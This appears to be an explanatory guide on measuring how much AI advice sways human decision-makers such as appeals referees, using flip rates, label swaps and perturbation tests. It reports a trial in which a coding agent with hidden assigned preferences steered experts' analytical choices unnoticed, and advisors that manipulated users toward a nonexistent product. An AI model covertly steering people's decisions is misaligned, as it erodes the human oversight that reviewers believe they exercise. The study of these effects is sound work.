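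Participants' final accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. They were less accurate than the AI in the first block and more accurate than it in the other three, so they overrode some of its errors. But in those three blocks they did worse than people had done before seeing any advice. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with the AI about 42% of the time.

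After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported a decline.

| | Advice first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy in the last block | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Reported the decline unprompted | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Reported it when asked | 10 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

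The researchers had expected judging first to help, but the people who did so were 12.5 points less accurate in the last block. Based on the spread of scores, the margin of error for that difference is about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The two groups did differ significantly in how their accuracy changed across the blocks. The results don't support the idea that judging first protects people from a failing AI.

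This is surprising, because the people who judged first had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Someone who is right 75% of the time unaided, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three of the first ten recordings and seven or eight of the last ten. Participants may have blamed themselves for the growing disagreement. Among those who judged first, confidence before seeing the advice fell from block to block, although their unaided accuracy did not change significantly. Trust in the AI also fell, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, but more slowly than confidence. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led people to doubt their own judgement before they doubted the AI.

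All participants saw the AI decline in the same order, and nobody worked with a stable AI. Tiredness could therefore explain some of the fall in accuracy, although the steady unaided accuracy of those who judged first makes this less likely. The lack of a stable AI for comparison matters more for the 18 people who reported a decline when asked, since some might have said the same about an AI that had not changed. The mismatched sound and display also make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong advice. Because the researchers asked about the decline only at the end, the study cannot show how many recordings passed before anyone noticed it.

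### The option to abstain or escalate

A referee who recognises that a draft is unreliable can correct it only if she can work out the right answer herself. If neither she nor the AI is reliable on that kind of appeal, she should pass it to someone else. She therefore has to know the limits of her own competence as well as the AI's.

To test this, the evaluator asks for a provisional ruling on every appeal and then offers the option to escalate. Suppose a wrong ruling costs 10 points and review by a senior referee, who always finds the right answer, costs 2. Escalating is worthwhile whenever the provisional ruling has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. In 100 appeals, the referee gets 20 provisional rulings wrong. She escalates 12 of those and 8 of the 80 she got right, so the total cost is

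8 × 10 + 20 × 2 = 120 points

Escalating nothing or escalating everything would lose 200 points, while escalating only the 20 wrong rulings would lose 40. She saved half of the points that could be saved, which shows that she had some idea of when she needed help. Counting her escalations would not have shown this, because someone who escalated 20 appeals at random would have the same count but lose 200 points.

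Helping people judge their own performance more accurately may not be enough to protect them from wrong AI advice. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, a tutorial reduced the average error in their self-assessments by about a third. But it did not measurably change how often people got the answer right when the AI was wrong.

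### When AI advice replaces "I don't know"

AI advice can also discourage people from declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

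Some participants could request the AI's answer in the first four experiments, while in the fifth it appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
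| Stored AI answers | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Confidence ratings, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence ratings, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment reminders, unpaid group | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment reminders, paid group | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. Paying people who had access to the AI made them more accurate, and they requested its advice less often when they had the choice. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without access.

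Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the level of certainty people require before they respond. Their confidence data also fit another explanation, which is that the AI changed how much people thought they knew, not how sure they needed to be. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering nearly everything was consistent with what they believed, but they were right on only 17% of the questions. If the second explanation is right, penalties for wrong answers will do little by themselves, because people who feel sure of an answer see no reason to decline.

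The experiments can't show how often people would abstain if the AI were usually right and answering were often sensible. Six questions also gave participants little chance to learn that this AI was bad at film details. An evaluator who adapts the test should include both questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong, and compare how often people decline to answer each kind.

### Updates and slow drift

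What a person learns about one model may not apply to its replacement. Three stronger models often answered Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest question. Someone who had learned from Step 3.5 Flash never to trust an AI on film details would reject many correct answers from them.

An update can change which tasks an AI gets right even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, asked AI tools to classify 12 school mathematics tasks by how much thinking they demand. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got seven right in October 2025. Seven weeks later, its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, also got seven right, but only four of them were the same tasks. A teacher who knew exactly which tasks the old version got right, and used Gemini only for those, would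 have gone from seven right answers to four. Coteach, a tool for teachers, fell from nine right to six over the same period, and its makers published no information about version changes.

Twelve tasks is a small sample, and a language model can answer the same question differently even without an update, so an evaluator should give each case to both versions several times. Bansal and colleagues describe a measure called *backward compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. For Gemini it was four out of seven, or 57%. Bansal and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which an update made an AI more accurate but people and the AI did worse together, because the AI made new errors on cases where people had learned to trust it.

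The cases where the two versions differ are also the best ones for repeating the forecasting test. If a referee's forecasts on those cases match the old version's results, her knowledge of the tool is out of date. A general announcement that the tool has improved could make this worse by encouraging her to trust it on appeals that it used to handle well and now gets wrong.

An AI's performance can also decline gradually. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes sudden drops, which can follow an abrupt change in the data, from slow declines that may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. The AI's answers may not show that its performance has declined. In tests of older models, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that as accuracy fell over a long conversation, replies became more alike and remained coherent.

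One person may miss a slow decline in a tool's accuracy. Suppose a referee recognises half of the wrong drafts she reads. If accuracy drops overnight from 95% to 75%, the errors she notices rise from one in 40 drafts to one in eight. She will notice three in about 24 drafts, whereas at 95% accuracy she would have had only about a 2% chance of noticing at least three. If accuracy instead slips to 90%, noticing three errors takes about 60 drafts. At 95% accuracy, she would still have noticed at least three in 60 drafts about 19% of the time, so she would have little reason to think that anything had changed.

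If twenty such referees logged the errors they noticed, they would together record about 60 in 1,200 drafts, compared with 30 before the decline. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the office can detect a change that no single referee could. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions. An evaluator should therefore test whether individual referees notice sudden failures and whether the office as a whole can detect slow ones.

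## Measuring the AI's influence when no answer is the right one

A claimant quits after her employer moves her to night shifts, because she can't work nights and care for her child. Whether she had good cause to quit may depend on how hard a referee thinks she should have looked for another arrangement, so two careful referees could rule differently on the same file. If an AI tool drafts a denial and the referee signs it, nobody can score the draft as right or wrong.

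Most measures of reliance, including relative AI reliance and signal detection, need ground truth, so they don't work when no answer is the right one. An agency could treat a panel's majority view as ground truth, but this would count a referee's defensible minority view as an error. Weight of advice works without ground truth but requires a numerical answer and an initial judgement. People often have no initial judgement on open questions, and asking for one makes them form it.

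When a decision has two defensible options, an evaluator can randomly assign which one the AI argues for and compare what people choose in each case.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the difference between two shares:

flip rate = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B

Suppose a referee decides 100 borderline appeals, and a coin flip for each one determines whether the AI's draft grants or denies the claim. She receives 50 drafts of each kind. She grants 40 of the 50 appeals whose draft grants the claim (80%) and 15 of the 50 whose draft denies it (30%), so her flip rate is 50 percentage points. The coin flips should make the two sets of appeals alike in every other way, so the difference is due to the drafts or to chance.

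She followed the draft in 40 + 35, or 75, of the 100 appeals. When the AI favours each option equally often, the two figures are linked:

share following = [a + (1 − b)] / 2 = (1 + flip rate) / 2

Here a is the share choosing A when the AI favours A, and b is the share choosing A when it favours B. A flip rate of 0 means following the AI 50% of the time, as someone who ignored it would. A flip rate of 72 points means following it 86% of the time.

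The share of choices that followed the AI is higher than the flip rate because it includes coincidental matches. If nobody deliberately goes against the AI, a flip rate of 72 points means that 72% of choices would have matched whichever option it recommended. The other 28% did not depend on the AI, but half of them matched its recommendation by chance, which adds 14 points to the share. If some people do react against the AI, the flip rate understates how many choices it affected, because those reactions offset some of the choices that followed it.

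The link holds only when the AI favours each option equally often. If 90 of 100 drafts grant the appeal, a referee who grants every appeal without reading the drafts will match 90% of them, but her flip rate will be 0.

Including a group that works without AI shows how far each kind of draft moves people's decisions. If referees without drafts grant 60% of these appeals, then drafts that grant the claim raised the grant rate by 20 percentage points, and drafts that deny it lowered the rate by 30.

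Measuring a flip rate takes more data than measuring a single rate, but it doesn't require anyone to establish the right answers. For a margin of error of 10 points, a flip rate needs up to 192 independent decisions for each lean, or 384 in total, compared with 96 for the share of wrong drafts accepted.

The evaluator has to check that both options are defensible, for example by asking experienced staff to decide the cases without AI. If nearly all of them choose the same option, the other may be worse. The arguments for both options should also be honest, because false claims would turn the test into a measure of how easily people are deceived. The manipulative advisors in the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues used this kind of deception, since one of the inferior options was a product that did not exist. Nonalgorithmic reports that the advisors moved preferences towards inferior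 options by up to 38 points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones. Scoring choices against the best option would detect that influence, but it can't detect influence when both options are defensible.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden lean

Herdağdelen and colleagues measured a flip rate in their trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Anthropic's own summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), says the trial tested the assumption that experts still decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence, even when an agent writes the code and runs the analysis.

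The specialists spent about an hour analysing the fictional farming cooperative's data with Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The cooperative's board had set a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% as the threshold for extending its advisory service to all farms. Turner lists the five decisions and the two options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
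| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms to assess | Full membership | Enrolled farms |
| Weighting | By production | Equal weight per farm |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

Adjusting levels means comparing the productivity of enrolled farms with that of other farms, after allowing for known differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed over time.

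A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants knew or guessed that the researchers had assigned the agent any preferences.

The researchers registered four quantities to estimate. The intervals below are approximate. They assume normally distributed errors and come from the p-values, except in the first row, where the interval comes from the sample size and allows for each person's four choices being completely alike.

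| Effect of the agent's lean | Estimate (points) | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate on the four analytical decisions | 72 | < 0.001 | 53 to 91 at the widest |
| Flip rate on the recommendation | 17 | 0.069 | −1 to 35 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 | −5 to 51 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 | < 0.001 | 21 to 85 at the widest |

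On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. Even at the low end of the interval, a flip rate of 53 points, they would have chosen it about three-quarters of the time.

The effect on the recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of 35 points. The trial had much less data on recommendations because each participant made only one, compared with four analytical decisions.

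The third quantity concerns people whose recommendation did not fit their own results, such as someone who estimated a 6% gain but still advised ending the service. The agent's lean may have made such mismatches more common, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell.

The fourth concerns people who had already taken a side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that 60% of them switched after the agent disagreed. The 53-point difference implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed. However, the agent had stated its preference first on 77% of the decisions, so participants can have taken a side before hearing the agent's on at most about 46 of 200. The coin flips would have made the agent disagree with them on about half of those. If the 60% is based on these cases, it comes from only about two dozen disagreements.

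### How the smaller choices can settle the recommendation

The agent could affect the recommendation without arguing for it. Suppose the service raises crop yield per hectare by 5% but yield per operating cost by only 2%. If the board's threshold is 3% to 4%, the first measure supports extending the service and the second supports ending it. A participant who accepts the agent's preferred measure and then applies the threshold honestly will reach the recommendation that the coin flip selected.

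Herdağdelen and colleagues found evidence of this indirect influence in a supplementary analysis. The leans on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so knowing the leans gave about ten more correct predictions among 50 people. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with so few people, the predictions may be less accurate for a new group, particularly if the researchers fitted and tested them on the same participants.

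An evaluator who randomised only the lean of the final recommendation would have found a 17-point effect and perhaps concluded that the experts were fairly independent. An evaluator could make the same mistake in an appeals office where the AI tool summarises the evidence but leaves the ruling blank. Evaluators should therefore randomise the lean at every decision point they can and check whether the early leans predict the final decision.

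Checking the finished work for mistakes would not reveal this influence because, as KIberblick points out, nothing about the chosen option is wrong. Turner adds that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend on choices its author barely considered.

### Persuaded or going along

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent's lean on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. An evaluator relying on interviews or confidence ratings would have missed most of the influence.

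As with Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender, these figures do not show whether people stopped thinking or were open to persuasion. An analyst might repeat the agent's argument because they found it convincing, or because they had no strong view and needed something to write. Leaving the agent out of the explanation is also ambiguous, since people who learn a good argument from a textbook don't always mention the textbook when they use it.

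Some details of the trial suggest that participants often went along with the agent. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option, and as a result many participants had heard only one side. But a participant who said nothing may still have thought about the choice, and one who already knew both methods had no need to ask about them.

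Evaluators cannot settle this by further analyzing the same choices. They have to change the argument and see whether people's choices change too. They can start by giving the recommendation without any argument. If the flip rate is just as high, people did not need the argument to change their choices, although they might have supplied reasons of their own.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses another design that separates a recommendation from the reasons for it. Each participant saw three AI advisors respond to eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers built the advisors from the participant's own values, so that one matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one only the decision, and one only the reasons. Participants chose which advisor they would rather ask, then said which, if any, they would consult on new tasks, let draft a message for review, or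 let act for them. If people prefer the advisor that shares only their decision to the one that shares only their reasons, agreement on the answer matters more to them than agreement on the reasons. An agency could adapt this by showing referees drafts that reach the ruling they favour on grounds they would reject.

### How far the result generalises

Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately gave the agent stronger preferences than it might otherwise have had. An ordinary assistant may mention both options or express a mild preference, so the 72 points don't estimate how much one would influence people. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and no farmer gained or lost from the result. The participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. A referee who has handled appeals for 20 years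 might have firmer views than they did.

凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, notes that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But the trial had 50 participants, so it could have missed moderate differences between such groups.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because it suits the results, so a late plan gives less protection. But the late plan can't explain the main finding. Even if the first 17 participants had followed the agent on every decision, the other 33 would have had to follow it on about 79% of theirs to produce the overall 86%. Their flip rate would still have been about 58 points. The late plan is more of a concern for the weaker results, which a small change in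 the analysis could alter.

The method also works better for groups than for individuals. One person in 16 would match the agent's lean on all four analytical decisions by chance, or about three people in a group of 50. A manager would need many more decisions from a particular referee to know whether that referee was independent.

Eleven other people did the analysis without AI, and the comparison seems to favour the agent strongly. 凤凰网 reports a median time of 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it, and serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. These percentages correspond to six of 11 people and three of 50. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, but the 55% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 79%.

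How the 11 people came to work without an agent matters more than the size of the sample. Coin flips decided which way each agent leaned, which supports the main results but does not make people without an agent comparable to people with one. Unless a separate lottery decided who worked alone, the 11 may have been less skilled at coding, joined at a different stage or put in less effort. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence of how many errors the agent prevented, though it is a reason to run a randomised test of error rates.

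If the agent did prevent most of those flaws, its influence on the open choices could be worth accepting. An organisation might agree to use the agent's preferred measure of productivity in return for code that works. It would still need to know that the agent, not its own experts, had chosen the measure.

### When everyone's AI leans the same way

In the trial, coin flips spread the agents' preferences evenly between the options, but real users of one model may all get an agent with the same preference. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a preference, it chose the same combination of options in 91% of 123 runs. If it had chosen at random between two options on each of five decisions, each combination would have appeared in about 3% of runs.

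Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, summarises a November 2026 essay by the management scholar Nicolai Foss on what this means for organisations. If three departments recommend the same investment after consulting the same AI system, their agreement may come from premises they got from it, so the organisation may not have three independent evaluations even though three people have approved the investment.

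The flip rate gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose three analysts each choose between two methods, and experts without AI split evenly between them. Three independent analysts would all choose the same method 25% of the time. If all three use an AI that favours the same method, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will all agree in

0.86³ + 0.14³ = 64%

of cases. That figure is probably too high for an agent without hidden instructions, because people may follow a milder preference less often. But even at 70% following, the three would all agree 37% of the time.

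An organisation could measure this directly by comparing how often reviewers agree when they share an AI with how often they agree without one. It could also give each reviewer an agent with a randomly assigned lean. In the example, this would bring full agreement back to 25%. Each reviewer would still be following an agent, but their disagreements would at least let the organisation see that the choice was open.

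Foss explains the trial using a distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A manager may have the right to approve an investment while the subordinate who gathers and analyses the information largely determines what she approves. Foss notes that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives of their own, but argues that they can influence a decision in a similar way. A referee has formal authority over an unemployment appeal because the decision requires her signature, and the flip rate gives some indication of whether she also has real authority.

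According to Heil, Foss thinks real oversight needs three things. Reviewers must have enough expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable. They must be able to consider alternatives instead of starting from the AI's assumptions, because even a conscientious review adds little if it accepts them. And they need the time, information and freedom from pressure to withhold approval. Foss thinks the trial is mainly evidence about whether reviewers can consider alternatives. He also worries about expertise, and asks how junior analysts will learn to judge competing specifications if they routinely accept the AI's.

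Foss thinks following an AI can help people, since it may point them to better assumptions or catch their errors. He also warns against treating 86% as a general rate of deference. His argument is strongest where an organisation treats agreement as confirmation. A single analyst who adopts a defensible method from an AI may do no harm, but if everyone in a field adopts the same one, the field will seem to have settled a question that nobody has examined. Herdağdelen and colleagues raise this concern about research and policy, including AI safety research.

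They suggest that agents give the strongest case for each option or ask for the user's view first. An evaluator can test either change by measuring the flip rate with and without it. The agent has to favour a randomly chosen option in both versions, because otherwise there is no influence to measure.

### Changing the label on the advice

People also influence each other in this way. KIberblick compares the agent to the person who speaks first in a meeting, whose proposal becomes the starting point, or anchor, for everyone else. All 50 participants worked with an AI, so the trial cannot show whether a human colleague with the same arguments would have influenced them as much.

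A label swap can help measure the AI's influence when no answer is the right one. The evaluator keeps the advice identical and randomly tells people that it comes from an AI or from a person. Any difference in choices beyond chance must then come from what people believe about the source. Goulas and colleagues used this approach in an experiment in *PNAS Nexus*.

Combining a label swap with randomly assigned leans gives a flip rate for each source. Suppose referees decide borderline appeals with these results:

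| Label on the advice | Granted when advice favours granting | Granted when advice favours denying | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Senior colleague | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

The same words moved referees 20 points more when they believed the words came from an AI. The other 30 points could reflect the arguments or referees' respect for any adviser. Without the assigned leans, the evaluator would see only how the label changed the choices. If both labels had flip rates of 50, a label swap alone would show no difference, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the advice had no influence.

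To measure the difference between two flip rates to within 10 percentage points, this design needs up to 384 independent decisions in each of its four cells, or 1,536 in total.

A label works only if people believe it. Advice in a chatbot's usual style may seem suspicious under a colleague's name, so the evaluator should ask people afterwards who they think wrote it. The labels should also differ only in the source they name. "AI tool" and "senior colleague" also differ in rank, so some of the 20 points might disappear if the second label were "new colleague".

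A difference between the labels can be reasonable. If the AI tool has a better record than senior colleagues on similar appeals, it makes sense to give its advice more weight. That reason is weaker when the decision is underdetermined, because a record of being right is little help in choosing between two defensible options. If a referee follows the tool more on such appeals than she would follow a colleague with the same argument, she may be treating its accuracy on questions of fact as a reason to defer to it on questions of judgement.

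## Testing whether the stated reasons drive the decision

A referee who denies an unemployment appeal has to write down why. Suppose she writes that the claimant missed three shifts without telling anyone. The claimant will assume that proof of a phone call to the supervisor would have changed the ruling. That may be false even if the referee is honest, because she may believe the missing call decided her ruling when the AI's draft did. In Anthropic's trial, most of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and their explanations could not show what had led to those choices.

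A *stated reason* is what a person says they based a decision on. A *perturbation test* changes one element of a case, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the decision changes. If a stated reason drives the decision, reversing the fact behind it should often reverse the decision.

### Why asking is not enough

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, that asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

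People also credited things that had no detectable effect. In another of the experiments, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns. Only some versions described the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with general theories about what causes such behaviour. An evaluator can check for this by asking referees who did not decide a case to guess their colleague's reasons. If their guesses match the reasons she gave, her explanation may come from the same general theories.

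Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which is what introspection is about, with the causes of the decision. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the fabrics and liked the last one best, without knowing that its position made her like it. This may defend introspection successfully, but it doesn't help the claimant, who needs to know what would have changed the ruling.

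The stocking experiment also cannot show which shoppers were wrong about why they chose, since some would have picked the right-most pair anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can identify individual errors. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and in at most 26% when later reports are included.

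Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. Some participants justified the choice with features that only the wrong face had, though a few described the face they had originally picked. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the stated reason drove the choice. The experiment does not show that people's explanations of their actual choices are false. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) later presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had become famous without leading to a research programme.

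In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on people who rate AI text. Developers use such ratings to train chatbots. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to justify their choice presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The raters missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

The justifications in Wu's study are less discouraging than that figure. Only 42 of the 200 drew on the swapped answer, while 69 fitted the answer the rater had chosen, which was no longer on the screen. Another 71 were too vague to trace. Many of the raters' preferences may also have been weak, because they agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. A referee who has spent an hour hearing a case is much more likely than these raters to notice if someone hands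 her the opposite ruling.

Professionals can still be wrong about what influenced them. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment in which Northcraft and Neale had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spend 20 minutes inspecting a house and then estimate its value. Agents who visited the same house received ten-page information packs that differed only in the listing price. For a house officially appraised at $135,000, raising the listing price from $119,900 to $149,900 raised the agents' average valuation from $114,204 to $128,754. Most of that rise came between listing prices of $119,900 and $129,900, and higher prices made little further difference. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations, though some may have been reluctant to admit using it.

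It is harder to say whether expertise makes people less accurate about what influences them. Requarth (2026) writes in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that the agents relied on the listing price as heavily as students did, but that the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. But the news site interest.co.nz, in what appears to be an account of the same research, reports that 81% of the agents and 63% of the amateurs denied any influence, which suggests that most of the students denied it too.

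Later studies suggest that experts are not always so easily swayed. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for agents and 86% for students, where 0% means the listing price has no effect on estimates and 100% means estimates change by as much as the listing price does. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, found that an anonymous expert's earlier valuation had no statistically significant effect on appraisers. A referee who says the draft did not influence her may therefore be right, and the evaluator has to change the case to find out.

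### How to run a perturbation test

The test uses *twin cases*, which are identical except for one element. The procedure has six steps.

1. Record the decision and the reasons. The referee reads the file and the AI's draft, rules on the appeal, and names the fact that decided it. She also says whether she would have ruled differently if that fact had been otherwise.
2. Build the twins. The evaluator copies each file and changes names, dates and other surface details so that the referee won't recognise it. Several weeks should pass before she sees the copy.
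3. Reverse the cited fact. If she denied the appeal because the worker never called in, the twin includes a record of the call.
4. In other twins, change a fact that she did not cite. It should be about as prominent as the cited fact, and the change should favour the opposite ruling, since otherwise she would have no reason to rule differently.
5. Repeat some cases with only the surface details changed. People sometimes decide the same case differently on another day, and these repeats measure how often.
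6. In the remaining twins, leave the facts alone and reverse the AI's advice.

The evaluator must keep the AI's advice fixed when changing a fact in the file. Suppose the evaluator adds the phone call and lets the AI write a new draft. If that draft recommends granting the appeal, a referee who signs every draft unread would grant it, and the result would look like proof that the phone call was her reason.

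A draft that mentions the altered fact creates another problem. If it says that the worker never called, leaving that sentence in the twin makes the draft false, but correcting it changes the advice. The evaluator can avoid this by removing the sentence from both versions of the draft. The recommendation to deny may then seem wrong in the twin, where the worker did call. This is intended, because a referee who really based her denial on the missing call should no longer accept the recommendation.

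A decision may also have more than one sufficient reason. If a worker missed three shifts and forged a doctor's note, the referee can sincerely cite both, and removing either would rightly leave the ruling unchanged. Her answer about what would have changed her mind helps identify such cases. The evaluator can then build a twin that reverses both facts.

### A worked example

Suppose an office has eight referees who between them decide 160 appeals. The evaluator builds one twin for each appeal and randomly assigns 40 twins to each of the four tests.

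| Element changed | Decisions that changed (of 40) | Share | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited fact | 10 | 25% | 19% |
| Uncited fact | 8 | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing | 4 | 10% | 0% |
| AI advice | 28 | 70% | 75% |

The last column corrects for noise, meaning the 10% of decisions that changed when nothing else did:

estimated effect = (share changed − noise) / (1 − 2 × noise)

Noise adds changes where the altered element made no difference and cancels some where it did. The formula corrects for both, assuming noise is equally common in all cases. For the advice, it gives (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80, or 0.75.

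The stated reason has little effect on the decision here. Reversing the cited fact changed only two more decisions than changing an uncited one (5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18). Reversing the advice changed 18 more decisions than reversing the cited fact (45 points, with a margin of about 20). Both margins would be wider if they accounted for the same eight people making all the decisions. If the draft stayed the same, a claimant who disproved the fact cited against her would still lose about three times in four.

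These numbers don't show that the referees lied or were wrong to follow the drafts. But the ruling doesn't give "the tool is usually right" as its reason, and a claimant can't rebut that reason with a phone record. If the four counts had been 30, 6, 4 and 8, they would have shown that the stated reasons mostly drove the decisions.

The result describes the office as a whole. Reading 320 files at 20 minutes each takes about 107 hours, or 13 hours for each referee. Testing one referee this thoroughly would take her nearly three working weeks.

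Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, used a related design to measure how much weight people give their own information relative to an AI's advice. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and decided first alone, then again after seeing the AI's recommendation. For the first 20 applicants, they saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it.

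| AI reasoning shown | Fall in agreement with the AI | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 points | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 8.7 points | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 9.0 points | 15.0 points |

In every group, the extra fact made people more accurate and less inclined to agree with the AI. But its effect was somewhat smaller when they could read the AI's reasoning, even though that reasoning did not cover personality fit. An evaluator who tests referees with bare recommendations could therefore overestimate how much the referees' own reading of the facts affects their decisions when they receive full drafts. The test should present the advice as it appears in everyday work.

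### Inferring the weights from many decisions

*Policy capturing* uses regression to infer how much each fact matters to a person, then compares the result with what the person says. It doesn't require anyone to see the same case twice. In a hiring task like the one above, an evaluator would vary the ratings and the AI's advice independently across many applicants and fit the equation

log-odds of hiring = constant + b₁ × education + b₂ × experience + b₃ × fit + b₄ × AI advice

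The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of hiring divided by the chance of not hiring. The AI advice counts as 1 if it favours hiring and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator also asks the manager to divide 100 points among the four considerations according to how much each mattered.

If the ratings run from 1 to 5, the effect of a rating's full range is four times its coefficient, and its inferred weight is that effect as a share of the total.

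| Consideration | Stated weight | Coefficient | Effect of full range | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 27% |
| Experience | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 27% |
| Personality fit | 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 13% |
| AI advice | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 33% |

The manager says that personality fit mattered most and the AI not at all, but her decisions suggest the reverse. The weights inferred from her decisions depend on the range of applicants, so a fact that hardly varies among them would seem to matter less than it does.

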